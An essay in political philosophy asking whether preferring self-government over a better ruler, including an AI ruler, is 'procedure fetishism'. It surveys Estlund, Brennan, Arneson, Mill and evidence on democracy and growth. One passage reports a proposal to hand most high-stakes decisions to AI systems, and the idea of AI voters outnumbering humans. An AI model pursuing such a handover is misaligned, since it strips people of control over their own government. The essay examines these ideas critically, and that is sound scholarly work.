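# The charge that valuing self-government over better outcomes is procedure fetishism

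## Self-government and the case of the better ruler

Under self-government, the people bound by collective decisions make those decisions, either directly or through representatives they can replace. Most of its defenders expect it to bring benefits such as peace, growth and protection of people's rights. Some also value it apart from its results, and would keep it even if a benevolent despot, a council of experts or an AI system would decide better. Critics accuse them of procedure fetishism, the error of valuing a means as if it were an end. The dispute belongs to democratic theory, the part of political philosophy concerned with what justifies rule by the people, and in recent years it has also entered arguments about AI.

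In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, the philosophers Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity has written an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. A country could amend its constitution to replace its legislature with this algorithm. They think its citizens would then lose part of what makes democracy valuable, and that a theory of democracy has to account for this loss. They don't claim that the loss settles whether to make the change, and they grant that a society as unjust as their own has weighty reasons to make it.

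The example predates their paper and goes back to *Collective Self-Determination*, a Princeton dissertation in which Zuehl (2016) argued that democracy gives people joint control over the structure of their social world, and with it a way of being at home there. Collective self-determination here means that a people shapes its own common life, whatever the quality of the result. Under the algorithm, the people no longer shape their common life, at least through legislation, but by assumption the laws are better in every other respect.

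### What the case holds fixed

The algorithm is one version of the better-ruler case, in which a non-democratic decision-maker, by stipulation, reliably produces better and fairer results than the people would. The more familiar version has a benevolent dictator who prevents famine, keeps the peace and scrupulously respects everyone's rights. Lovett and Zuehl also mention this version and find something missing from the dictator's country. But the example is a poor test of what is missing, because too many things could explain the lack. The dictator's successor may be a brute, and the dictator himself stands above everyone else, which many people find objectionable however kindly he behaves.

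These explanations don't apply to the algorithm. Its laws are perfectly just and it is a reliable source of them, so there is no reason to worry about error or decay. Just laws don't favour one group over another, so nobody can complain of unfair treatment. There is no human master, and Lovett and Zuehl point out that everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm. They add that coercion is plausibly a relation between agents, in which case a program cannot coerce anybody. If a sense of loss remains, it seems to concern the people's influence over their own government, rather than anything that influence usually secures.

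Real cases can't separate the value of self-government from the value of its results. When an autocracy outperforms a democracy on some measure, a defender of democracy can say that the autocrat has been lucky and the success won't last, or that the figures leave out the people in prison. Such replies will often be true, but they are still about results, and a defender who has no other kind of argument has already agreed with the critic that results are what matter.

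The stipulations make the algorithm too fantastic for some philosophers to judge with any confidence. Lovett and Zuehl answer that it is only a high-tech version of government by the "dead hand of the past", an old complaint usually associated with Thomas Jefferson. An entrenched constitution ties the living to choices they did not make, and many people think this undemocratic even though the constitution's framers are dead and can hardly dominate anyone. Niko Kolodny, who rests the value of democracy on social equality, is unpersuaded. He thinks that if rigid constitutions are bad, they are bad for their effects. I think the comparison helps Lovett and Zuehl less than they suppose. People who dislike old constitutions may well dislike them for being outdated, and the algorithm never becomes outdated because it takes in current conditions. People have also had long experience of rulers who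 promised perfect justice, so some of the discomfort with the deity's program may be ordinary distrust that no stipulation can remove. The sense of loss is evidence of a value, but fairly weak evidence until someone explains what the value is.

The case sets aside whether the better ruler has a right to govern. David Estlund calls the mistaken inference from knowing best to having the right to give orders the "expert/boss fallacy." Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this idea to superintelligent systems, arguing that even a record of better policy would not show that such a system has a right to govern. That may be so, but if a people freely adopted the algorithm through its own constitutional procedure, and so gave it whatever authority it needed, one could still ask whether they were foolish to do it.

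### Authorship, welfare and flourishing

What is lost when the algorithm takes over is best called human authorship. A decision has this property when it comes from the intentions of the people it governs, rather than merely matching their wishes or interests. Lovett and Zuehl first draw this distinction in private life. It is valuable, they say, to be with a partner one has chosen rather than one assigned by lottery. If the lottery happened to pick the person you would have chosen, your life would match your aims perfectly, but you still would not have authored that part of it, because your aims had nothing to do with how it came about.

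Some proposed political systems imitate authorship more closely than a lottery does. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman discusses the writer Jamie Susskind's idea of "data democracy", in which a central system infers what citizens want from their travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates. Susskind imagines politicians using the results, and Lechterman adds that a computer might as well turn them into policy directly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the same possibility under the name of Multivac, the giant computer in Isaac Asimov's stories, and considers whether a government that tracked the population's known wishes this way might be more democratic than existing ones. It concludes that this is largely not the case, because citizens would lack equal control and the means to contest decisions or hold anyone to account.

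Another reason to deny that data democracy supplies authorship is that citizens' behaviour causes the laws without expressing any intention about them. A woman who buys a train ticket to visit her sister has formed no intention about railway policy. A law inferred from her ticket and a million others carries out nobody's decision about railways, however well it suits all the passengers. The deity's algorithm is further still from authorship, since it need not depend on anyone's wishes. It is hard to explain how millions of people could have a common intention. Lovett and Zuehl propose joint authorship as an answer, meaning the relation citizens have to policies that express intentions they share.

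Authorship is also separate from equality, though democracies normally aim at both. Lovett and Zuehl define democracy by two conditions: citizens have equal political power, and their combined power largely determines what the state does. Only the second amounts to self-government. A country that adopted John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes would lack political equality, but its citizens could still shape policy together. Under the algorithm, citizens are perfectly equal but have no influence over policy.

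In the case of the better ruler, welfare means how well people's lives go in health, income, safety and satisfaction, leaving aside any value of governing themselves. Flourishing means living well in the full sense, which may include activities and relationships as well as welfare. The case depends on this distinction because if welfare included the good of self-government, nobody could simply stipulate that a ruler gives people more of it, and the defender of democracy would win by definition.

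People assert that self-government is part of flourishing more often than they argue for it. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how closely chatbots follow written rules of behaviour, gives the example of a user who asks whether AI control of human affairs would actually be bad, given that the systems would probably make better decisions. The model answer includes the claim that human flourishing "typically involves agency and self-determination". A sceptic will want to know why, since healthy, safe and contented people under good laws don't obviously lack anything.

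### Instrumental, intrinsic and constitutive value

Much of the argument depends on the different ways a thing can be valuable. Ziliotti (2020), in *Democracy's Value*, complains that the basic terms have no agreed meanings and that theorists have sometimes talked past each other. She illustrates the distinctions with everyday examples. A fence round a house has instrumental value because it keeps the family safe, and if a dog did that better, the family could take the fence down without regret. Friendship has intrinsic value. People value a friend for the friend's own sake, and someone who keeps up the acquaintance only for personal gain isn't properly a friend.

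The remaining kind of value that matters here is the value a thing has as part of something good. Ziliotti calls it "contributory", though "constitutive" is the more common word. One of her examples is the wing of an aeroplane, but passengers care about a wing mostly for its effects. Her other example, the 1963 March on Washington, works better. The people who joined were part of the march itself and did not produce it in the way a fence produces safety. The march could not have existed without marchers, even though people could have pursued its aims by other means.

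Some parts matter more to a whole than others. The march could have gone ahead without any one ordinary marcher, but on Ziliotti's view it would not have been the same without Martin Luther King. Similarly, a person might hold that no life can go fully well without a share in self-government, or only that such a share is one good among many and that people can replace it with others. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it gives a people much less reason to refuse the algorithm.

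Kolodny's case shows why the confusion over labels matters. He thinks democracy is valuable because it helps to make up a society without superiors and inferiors. Lovett and Zuehl call this intrinsic value, because they use "intrinsic" for any value that doesn't reduce to causal effects, including the value of a part. Ziliotti calls it extrinsic value, because on her usage a thing that gets its value from a larger whole is not valuable in itself. Readers therefore can't tell what the sentence "democracy has intrinsic value" commits its author to without checking the definitions.

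Here, a thing has instrumental value when it is good for its effects, intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake, independently of anything else, and constitutive value when it is part of a good thing rather than a cause of it. Instrumentalism is the view that only results can justify a way of deciding. Proceduralism is the view that a way of deciding can have value apart from its results, which may be intrinsic or constitutive. Someone who calls self-government good in itself has no further explanation to give of its value, while someone who calls it part of living well has to explain what living well is and why self-government belongs to it.

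Neither claim implies that self-government always takes priority. Ziliotti notes that even an intrinsic good is only a pro tanto good, meaning that it counts in favour of something but can be outweighed. For example, we care about a friend for the friend's own sake, but sometimes other people or things rightly come first.

### From philosopher-rulers to AI systems

Plato wanted philosophers to govern because they knew what was good. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) traces the premise that "the one who sees more governs better" from Plato through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and pains and the central planners of the twentieth century to present proposals for government by AI. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard modern answer to this view, which he called guardianship. He argued that rule by superior knowers demands more knowledge and virtue than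 anyone can be expected to have, and that no actual group has shown the competence. Jason Brennan has since argued for epistocracy, which gives more political power to better-informed citizens, but these citizens still have human limits.

Rost argues that a superintelligent system might meet the test of knowledge that human guardians fail. We would then learn whether Dahl had found a flaw in guardianship itself or only in the available guardians. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything, governs by its own judgment about justice and the common good, and is not bound by people's preferences. If it secured better outcomes, he argues, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard a handover as a moral obligation. A handover is a transfer of final decisions from a people to another decision-maker, whole or partial, revocable or not.

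The algocrat is a less tidy example than the deity's program, however, because the program has no will, while a system with judgments of its own might count as an agent. If it does, the stipulation that nobody has a master is open to challenge. On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Rost uses here, a person is unfree whenever some agent has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with her, whether or not the agent uses it. A perfectly kind AI ruler would therefore still dominate citizens who had no effective control over it. Citizens may also have human masters, since *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* warns that handing government to AI would concentrate the power of correction among the system's developers and operators. Anyone who recoils from AI government may be objecting to these forms of domination, and not to rule by an algorithm as such.

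Still, the case is less remote than it was for Plato's readers, because some people now seriously argue for a handover. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, on the ground that they could surpass humans in virtue, intelligence and speed. There must first be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. They must also be good at moral philosophy, be ready to revise their values, and have proved themselves on smaller things, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog says present systems are not coherent enough. Part of the reply to the worry that humans would lose their say is the instrumentalist point that, on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters and democratic input doesn't.

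Bentham's Bulldog also compares the plan to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to others. The comparison leaves out that voters can take the power back. One suggested route is to give AI systems political rights and let them gain power by outnumbering human voters. The electorate might then still govern itself in a sense, but humans would be a small minority of it.

Public opinion is less hostile to such ideas than one might guess. Lechterman reports a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. Answering a poll has no direct consequences, though, and some respondents were perhaps only expressing dissatisfaction with their politicians. People could also hand final decisions to AI through habit, without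 anyone proposing it or voting on it. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, citizens already defer to officials and technical experts between elections, many have stopped voting, and AI makes deferring more convenient.

If people were offered a ruler as good as the one stipulated, some would still want to refuse. The first question is whether their attachment to self-government is a mistake. If it isn't, the next question is how much health, income or safety a people could reasonably give up to keep governing itself.

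## What makes valuing a procedure a fetish

A fetish, in the older sense of the word, is an object that people credit with powers it doesn't have. Where value is concerned, the usual example is the miser, who begins by wanting money for what it can buy and ends by wanting it so much that he buys nothing. Critics think that someone who would keep self-government even in the better-ruler case has made the miser's mistake about voting and legislating. Their argument has three premises:

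1. Procedures for making collective decisions exist to produce good decisions.
2. A rival procedure would produce better decisions than self-government does.
3. To keep the worse procedure is to prize a means after it has stopped serving its end.

They conclude that anyone who would still choose self-government is a procedure fetishist.

The argument has a gap, because people can make a thing for one purpose and have other good reasons to value it. Families cook dinner because they need to eat, but if a pill could feed them better, a family could keep having dinner together without being mistaken about nutrition. To reach the conclusion, the critic has to say that the value of a procedure lies *wholly* in the decisions it produces. The argument then more or less works, but its opening premise is now instrumentalism itself, which the defender of self-government denies.

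Two legal scholars use almost the same phrase for a different charge. Nicholas Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) argues that requiring American agencies to consult, explain themselves and answer to courts often just stops them from doing their job, though lawyers tend to assume that more such requirements make agencies more legitimate and accountable. Monika Zalnieriute uses "procedural fetishism" to describe how companies and governments in digital governance respond to worries about their power with transparency and procedural safeguards that leave that power intact. Klein's *Democracy against Proceduralism* makes a related complaint, that theorists who identify democracy with fair voting overlook how parties, unions and other groups organise power. One could agree with all three and still choose self-government over a better ruler, because a self-governing people can abolish a useless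 consultation requirement.

### Democracy as a tool

Jason Brennan defends instrumentalism in *What Is Democracy Worth?* (2016), an essay on the website of the Foundation for Economic Education. He compares three things that people value. A hammer is good for driving nails, and its owner will gladly swap it for a tool that works better. People value a painting partly for who made it and how. A scribble by Picasso on a napkin might sell for a hundred thousand dollars, while the same scribble by you or me would be worthless. Persons are ends in themselves. Brennan says most philosophers value democracy the way they value paintings or persons. He thinks it is valuable only in the way a hammer is, and that if we can find a form of government that works better, we are obliged to use it.

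Brennan's main argument is against pure proceduralism, the view that whatever a democracy decides is just because a democracy decided it. Suppose that a majority, after impeccable deliberation, voted to permit the rape of children. Nobody believes that this would make it permissible, so there must be standards for judging decisions that don't depend on how people reached them. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that democracy is valuable only as a tool, like a hammer. One can think that a people made a terrible decision and still see some value in their deciding for themselves. Brennan's own definition of instrumentalism is milder than his conclusion, since it says that a tendency to find right answers justifies a procedure "at least in part", which leaves room for other justifications. The buyer who values the napkin for its origin is also closer to the defender of democracy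 than Brennan allows, because the defender too thinks that where a thing came from can matter. Some people, however, will say that the buyer is a fetishist.

Richard Arneson develops the instrumentalist view in more detail. Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, starts from a line in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that things should belong to the people who are good for them. The play applies this first to land and later to political power. Arneson accepts the principle and holds that a person has a right to political power only to the extent that giving it to her has the best consequences overall. In his view, citizens of a modern society are no more entitled by birth to an equal say than a nobleman is to rule. But the nobleman claims a power that he denies to others, while the citizen claims one that everyone else can have too, so perhaps the nobleman's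 claim is wrong because it is unequal.

Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, states the general instrumentalist position that any political regime is a tool, to be judged entirely by its consequences compared with those of the available alternatives. He requires only that the standard for assessing consequences be impartial. It could be people's well-being, the distribution of resources, or how far people relate to one another as equals. This makes instrumentalism hard to refute, because many of the goods that people cite in favour of democracy can be counted as results. But if self-government itself counted as a result, the view could become empty, because instrumentalists and defenders of self-government would have nothing to disagree about. The charge of fetishism therefore needs a list of results that excludes self-government.

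Arneson uses an example to argue that nobody has a basic right to a say. Five strangers are in danger high on a mountain and must rope together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers and two have never climbed. The novices propose that all five have an equal say in the route, since it affects them all equally. Arneson sides with the experienced three, even when they use their greater strength to get their way. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if their taking part makes it worse and imposes serious, avoidable costs on others. He then changes the example to meet two objections. The first is that the high stakes may hide a weak right to a say, so he makes the slope gentler, and a wrong turn now means only broken bones or a freezing night. The second is that people may tolerate in an emergency what they would not tolerate for long, so he makes the mountain so tall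 that the climbers spend their whole lives descending it.

The original example is persuasive, but there everyone on the rope has the same goal, to get down alive, so it is clear what competence means. In politics people disagree about the goal, and Arneson says that we have no idea how to construct a neutral test for knowing what justice requires. The lifelong version is much less persuasive. After ten years on the mountain the novices would have learned to climb, and the three leaders would be deciding where everyone sleeps and what they carry as well as which way to go. Many people will feel that the other two should now have some say, even if the leaders would choose slightly better. In any case, Arneson is arguing against a *right* to a say. A defender of self-government only needs to claim that having a say is worth something, which could be true even if nobody has a right to it when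 other people's lives are at risk.

Another of Arneson's examples is harder for defenders of self-government to answer. A boatload of refugees sinks near a beach, and the sunbathers can save them all if they follow the orders of the few who have lifeguard training. Arneson argues that because the sunbathers have a duty to help, they also have a duty to obey. If only an undemocratic government could function well in a country, its citizens would likewise have a duty to cooperate with it. Unlike a miser, who mostly harms himself, voters who insist on governing badly also harm people who would have been safer under someone else.

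### Fair coins and fallible juries

Fairness is an obvious candidate for a value that a procedure has apart from its results, but Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, challenges the idea that it is the main value of democracy. A vote seems fair because it gives every adult an equal chance of influencing the outcome. Tossing a coin between two proposals is fair in the same way, since everyone has the same zero chance of influencing the result, and it costs much less than an election. Yet hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss, so people must value something else in a vote. Estlund suggests that we want the process to take account of people's views because we expect those views to be better than random.

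Another possible explanation is that a coin, like the legislative algorithm, gives the people no influence over their laws. So Estlund's challenge shows that equal chances aren't enough, but not that good decisions are what the coin lacks.

Arneson also discusses coin tosses as a possible example of a procedure that is fair in itself. Suppose that someone has to give a thing that can't be divided, such as the last seat in a lifeboat, to one of two people with equal claims to it. It seems that she should toss a coin rather than simply pick one of them, although one person gets the seat either way. Arneson says that one could accept on this basis that some procedures are fair in themselves and still deny that democracy is one of them. But anyone who accepts this has given up the general claim that procedures matter only for the decisions they produce, and would need a separate argument to show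 that self-government matters only for its decisions.

Juries show how a procedure can matter beyond the correctness of its decisions, even if its value depends partly on a tendency to decide correctly. Brennan says that juries exist to discover the truth, and that their supporters would give them up if they learned that another system was better at it. Estlund also thinks that a trial needs some tendency to reach the truth. If it convicted people at random, nobody would have any reason to respect the verdict. But if a trial has that tendency, its verdict has moral force even when it is wrong. A jailer who privately believes that the jury made a mistake still may not release the prisoner. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way. Other procedures may be more accurate, but in his view democracy does better than chance, and it is the most accurate procedure that no reasonable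 point of view has grounds to reject.

If Estlund is right, the quality of a procedure's decisions isn't all that matters about it, but his account gives people little reason to value self-government for itself. Suppose people could no longer reasonably doubt the legislative algorithm's expertise. That objection to the algorithm would disappear, and since it is also more accurate than voting, Estlund's account would seem to favour it.

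### Whether the rival is really better

Outside the better-ruler case, most instrumentalists don't believe that a rival would do better than democracy. Arneson says he supports democracy on instrumental grounds. In *Why we should stop fetishizing democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2021) struggles to think of autocracies that have done well at securing any plausible set of goods. He cites Amartya Sen's finding that famines tend not to happen in democracies, and evidence that democracies violate human rights much less than autocracies do. Brennan is less satisfied with the present system and thinks there is a good chance we already know of a better one, but he wants to test this by experiment.

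The charge of fetishism is therefore mostly about what people would do if circumstances changed. A woman might vote all her life for reasons Arneson would approve of, and be a fetishist only because she would keep voting if those reasons disappeared. The charge still matters, because the reasons could disappear. Arneson worries that democracies may be unable to solve climate change, because their voters would have to make sacrifices for future generations and for poor people far away. He sensibly adds that a problem with democracy doesn't show that any alternative would handle it better.

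Arneson points out that rule by experts might produce better laws but still leave people worse off than democracy would, because giving everyone a vote may encourage public spirit and make people more willing to cooperate. Anyone using the argument to support an actual handover of power would therefore have to show that the overall results would be better, not just that the new ruler would make better decisions.

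A more radical response is to deny that political decisions can be better or worse independently of how people make them. Few people can really believe this. As Estlund says, anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust already accepts at least one truth that doesn't depend on how decisions are made. The political philosopher Valentini holds the more moderate view that how we should value democracy depends on how deeply people reasonably disagree about justice. If the disagreement is thin, we should value democracy only instrumentally, if at all. If it is deep, as she thinks it usually is in real politics, we should also value democracy intrinsically, because justice then requires it. On this view, no ruler could make a deeply divided society fully just simply by giving it good laws.

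### Rule worship and the fetishism of goods

The last premise describes keeping the worse procedure as prizing a means that no longer serves its end. This is usually an exaggeration, because a democracy in which people live decently still serves its end, even if something else would serve it better. There can also be good reasons to keep an inferior tool. A carpenter who keeps using his grandfather's hammer when the shops sell better ones need not have any false beliefs about hammers. He may simply like using something that belonged to his grandfather, however well it works. He would look more like a fetishist if he had no such reason and could say only that it was his hammer and he was keeping it.

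J. J. C. Smart made a similar accusation in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), where he charged some of his fellow utilitarians with "rule worship". They held that we should follow the rules that have the best results when people generally follow them. Smart thought that keeping such a rule, even when we know that breaking it in a particular case would do more good, makes an idol of the rule. He accepted rules of thumb for people who are in a hurry or don't trust their own calculations, but he objected to keeping a rule after doing the calculation and having every reason to trust it. The better-ruler case similarly gives us every reason to trust the ruler.

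In his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen made a complaint of the same form against John Rawls. Rawls assesses how well off people are by their share of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which are useful whatever people want to do with their lives. Sen found an element of fetishism in this, because it measures the goods people have and not what those goods do for them. A man who can't walk may need much more money than his neighbour to live equally well, so giving them the same income can leave him worse off.

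These accusations have some force because the accused have already agreed that what they value is a means. Smart's opponents justified rules by their results, and Rawls described primary goods as all-purpose means, so the critic can accuse them of inconsistency. But someone who thinks that self-government is part of a people's living well has never agreed that it is only a means. The critic has to show that she is wrong about what self-government is worth, and he can't do that by calling her a fetishist, because she is one only if instrumentalism is true.

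The accusation does work against a different sort of democrat, one who has always defended self-government by pointing to peace and prosperity but, when offered a ruler who would bring more of both, refuses and can't say why.

### Intrinsic value as a useful myth

Ahlstrom-Vij gives the most explicit account of what makes an attachment to democracy a fetish. His paper replies to Robert Talisse, who argues in *Overdoing Democracy* (2019) that democracy is harming itself. Talisse thinks democracy is intrinsically valuable, as an ideal of government among equals, and that this ideal requires citizens to reason together about politics almost all the time. But people mostly spend their time with others like themselves, and groups of like-minded people tend to become more confident in more extreme versions of what they already think. As a result, citizens can no longer treat their opponents as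 equals. Talisse wants to keep the ideal and make more room for nonpolitical activities. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks it would be better to give up the belief that democracy is intrinsically valuable.

Ahlstrom-Vij calls this belief a fetish on two grounds. The first is value autonomisation, a term he takes from the epistemologists Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson for coming to value something independently of the results that first made it seem valuable. The second is obsession. Some people care about democracy so much that they get in the way of the good it could do, like a person whose fixation on exercise ruins his health. Value autonomisation is enough on its own, so someone who votes every few years and otherwise never thinks about politics could still be a fetishist in Ahlstrom-Vij's sense.

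Value autonomisation alone is an odd basis for a charge of fetishism, because the term doesn't imply that anyone has made a mistake. Goldman and Olsson used it for a psychological process they thought might explain why people value knowledge more than true belief. One of their examples is good motives. We may first value kindness because kind people do helpful things, but we come to value it even when an attempt to help fails. This hardly shows that we are wrong about kindness. To support the charge of fetishism, Ahlstrom-Vij has to add that democracy lacks the value people now see in it, but he says only that it is "far from clear" that democracy has this value.

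Ahlstrom-Vij also has a theory of why people came to believe that democratic decisions are legitimate whether or not they are good. European monarchies defended themselves with myths about the divine right of kings, and he thinks democracy needed myths of its own. The belief let democrats set aside the common objection that the people would make bad decisions. It was also useful once democracies existed, because they work better if people don't constantly second-guess the results. This is plausible, but Ahlstrom-Vij gives no historical evidence that the belief spread for this reason.

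Ahlstrom-Vij concedes that a fetish can be a good thing, since the myth was useful. People who love virtue for its own sake may behave well more reliably than people who always think about the consequences, and people who think democracy is good in itself may be more willing to accept it when they lose. But he thinks that in the United States the belief now does more harm than good. If citizens saw democracy as having a purpose, they would find it easier to consider whether to run it differently.

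These arguments concern whether the belief is useful, but a harmful belief can still be true. If thinking that democracy is intrinsically valuable makes Americans quarrel, that is a reason to wish they thought about it less, but not much of a reason to think they are wrong. Ahlstrom-Vij calls his argument for instrumentalism "indirect" and doesn't claim to have dealt with every objection to that view. It is also doubtful that the belief causes the trouble. We can value friendship for its own sake without spending every hour with our friends, and we should be able to value self-government for its own sake without discussing politics in the supermarket. Talisse needs a demanding theory of deliberation to connect valuing self-government with that kind of discussion, and his readers can reject the theory and still value self-government for its own sake.

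Ahlstrom-Vij makes the better point that pursuing a valuable ideal can be worthless or worse, as many revolutions have shown. This counts against Talisse's claim that democracy as people practise it gets its value from the ideal to which it aspires. Even if perfect self-government would be a great good, it doesn't follow that the elections we actually have share any of that value, when many voters know little about the candidates and have almost no effect on the result.

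### How a means can become part of an end

The main reply to the charge of fetishism comes from John Stuart Mill, whom Ahlstrom-Vij cites for his own purposes. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill explains how people can want virtue for its own sake if happiness is the only ultimate end. He argues that virtue was not originally part of that end but can become part of it. People who love virtue disinterestedly want it as part of their happiness and no longer as a means to it.

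People may have first valued self-government for its results, but if Mill is right, that does not show that they are wrong to value it for its own sake now. Many good things start out as means. A lonely man might join a choir to make friends, and find twenty years later that singing is one of the best things in his life. Having plenty of friends by then would not be a reason to stop.

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks Mill is describing a useful mistake, in which people treat virtue as intrinsically valuable when only happiness is. But if virtue has become part of these people's happiness, they aren't mistaken about its place in their lives. It has constitutive value for them, and they would lose something if they had the other benefits of virtue without virtue itself.

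But Mill says the same about money. In itself it is no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles", yet people come to want it for its own sake, often very intensely. It seems to follow that hoarding has become part of the miser's happiness, and then the miser, the standard example of a fetishist, isn't making a mistake either. Mill's distinction is that the love of money often makes a person harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes him a blessing to them. This is a good reason to encourage one and discourage the other. But it doesn't help someone who would refuse the better ruler, because by stipulation her attachment to self-government makes people worse off in other respects, so judged by its effects it looks more like the love of money.

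There is also an old objection that a means can't literally become part of someone's happiness. The miser's coins are in a box, not in his mind, so only the pleasure he gets from having them can be part of his happiness. By the same reasoning, a citizen's happiness might include the pleasure she takes in governing, but not the governing itself. A ruler could give her that pleasure by holding elections and secretly ignoring the votes. Most people would feel cheated if they found out. But to say that they had lost something even if they never found out, one has to hold that living well includes actually doing certain things, which Mill's argument about virtue doesn't establish.

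So Mill shows that an attachment that began with a thing's usefulness need not be a mistake, but he doesn't show that the attachment to self-government isn't a mistake. A defender still has to say what self-government is good for. She can't say that it leads to better decisions, because in the better-ruler case it doesn't. She also can't just repeat that it is good in itself. Bagg, who defends democracy, warns in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* that this helps democracy's critics, because it suggests that democrats have nothing to rely on except a blind faith in the will of the people. He advises giving an instrumental justification instead. That may be best in practice, but it doesn't answer an opponent who has stipulated that self-government produces worse results.

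The defender needs a good that has self-government as one of its parts. The man in the choir could explain to someone who has never sung what he gets from it, perhaps by saying that he and the others make something together that none of them could make alone. It is hard to imagine the miser saying anything comparable about his coins. To explain self-government in this way, the defender would have to identify something that citizens have when they make their own laws and would lack if the legislative algorithm made them. The defender would also have to give people who don't already care about this a reason to care.

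Ahlstrom-Vij may have pointed to such a good himself. He suggests that the purpose of democracy is self-realisation, as Mill understood it, and he treats this as a separate good that democracy helps to bring about. But if people realise themselves partly by running their common affairs, governing themselves is part of self-realisation, and they would lose that part if a better ruler governed for them. An instrumentalist can reply that people also realise themselves in their work, friendships and choirs, and would have more time for these if they didn't have to govern. A defender of self-government then has to explain what it gives people that these other activities don't.

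## Defences that appeal to results, equality or freedom from domination

A defender of self-government may not need to explain what is good about people making their own laws. Many democrats argue instead that democracies get better results than other governments, that no citizen should have more power than another, or that people with a master aren't free. In most countries today these are good reasons to want elections. The better-ruler case tests whether they would still be reasons if people could have an excellent ruler, especially one that wasn't human.

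### Democracy and economic growth

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether democracy makes countries richer. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that a country that becomes a democracy will have about 20 per cent more GDP per person after 25 years than it would have had otherwise.

Simply comparing democracies with autocracies can't establish this, because the two differ in history, culture and much else. Comparing the same country before and after it becomes democratic can also mislead. Countries tend to become democratic just after their economies have slumped, so some of the later growth may be recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore predict each country's income from its own recent past, and see whether democracy adds anything to the prediction. Their main model is:

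*y*(c,t) = β·*D*(c,t) + γ₁·*y*(c,t−1) + γ₂·*y*(c,t−2) + γ₃·*y*(c,t−3) + γ₄·*y*(c,t−4) + α(c) + δ(t) + ε(c,t)

Here *y* is the logarithm of GDP per person in country c in year t, and *D* is 1 if the country is a democracy that year and 0 otherwise. The γ terms carry over the effects of income in the previous four years, including any slump. The term α allows for permanent differences between countries, δ for events that affect every country in a given year, and ε for everything else. The immediate effect of being a democracy is β, which is about 0.8 per cent of GDP per person. The effect then builds up, because income in one year depends heavily on income in the years before. The long-run effect is β divided by one minus the sum of the γs, or 0.787/(1 − 0.963), which is about 21 per cent. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be much smaller or larger.

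The calculation works only if the countries that became democracies weren't already on course to grow faster than others with similar recent incomes. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption. A new generation of reformers, for example, might have brought in both elections and better economic policies. They therefore also use regional waves of democratisation, which often start in neighbouring countries and can push a country towards democracy for reasons that have little to do with its own economy. This method gives a gain of about 25 per cent over 25 years. The growth seems to come from more investment, better schooling and health care, and less unrest, though the evidence for these causes is less clear.

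Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, objects that such estimates assume democracy has the same effect in every country. He estimates a separate effect for each of 61 countries that became democracies, and uses countries that never did to account for trends that would have affected the 61 anyway. The average effect is still positive, but at about 10 per cent it is at best half the size of the earlier estimates. He also shows that the result from regional waves becomes statistically insignificant when between 3 and 7 per cent of the observations are dropped, while his own result holds until about a third are dropped.

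So democracy probably makes countries richer on average, although how much richer is uncertain. But this finding compares democracies with the autocracies that existed between 1960 and 2010, few of which had excellent rulers. The typical democracy in the data isn't very impressive either. Acemoglu and colleagues remark that becoming a democracy wouldn't turn North Korea into South Korea, but would bring it closer to countries such as Bangladesh and Nepal. Someone who values self-government only because it brings growth has no reason to refuse a ruler who, by stipulation, would bring more.

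An unelected ruler with the money and the will could also copy much of what democracies do well, such as building schools and clinics. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2023), in *How does democracy cause growth?*, tried to identify the institutions responsible for democracy's effect on growth. If these included independent courts, for example, a country might be able to give up elections and still keep the courts.

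### Rules that people choose for themselves

People may behave better under a rule because they chose it, a benefit of self-government that would be harder for a ruler to copy. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) tested this in *Institutions and Behavior* with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both refuse than if both cooperate.

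After several rounds, the players voted on whether to introduce a fine for anyone who refused to cooperate with a partner who did. A computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote or make the choice itself, and the players learned which it had done. Players cooperated more when their group's vote had introduced the fine than when the computer had imposed the same fine.

The random step matters because groups that vote for a sensible rule may simply contain more cooperative people, who would cooperate more under any rule. When the researchers compared only players who had voted for the fine but had received it in different ways, the difference remained.

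It is less clear why the vote mattered. The players may have felt more bound by a rule they had made. But they also learned from a successful vote that many of the others wanted the fine, and so probably meant to cooperate. This would have been useful to know because, even with the fine, cooperating was the better choice only if one's partner cooperated too. If the vote worked by spreading information, a ruler could perhaps get the same effect by publishing an opinion poll. A short laboratory game is also very different from a country in which each person casts one vote among millions.

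But if authorship does improve behaviour, a tax law written by the legislative algorithm would raise less money than the same law passed by the people, because more of them would cheat. The algorithm would need to write laws good enough to make up the difference. Arneson's warning that better laws might not leave people better off would then be more than a theoretical possibility, and real rulers who were better overall than the people would be rarer than they seem.

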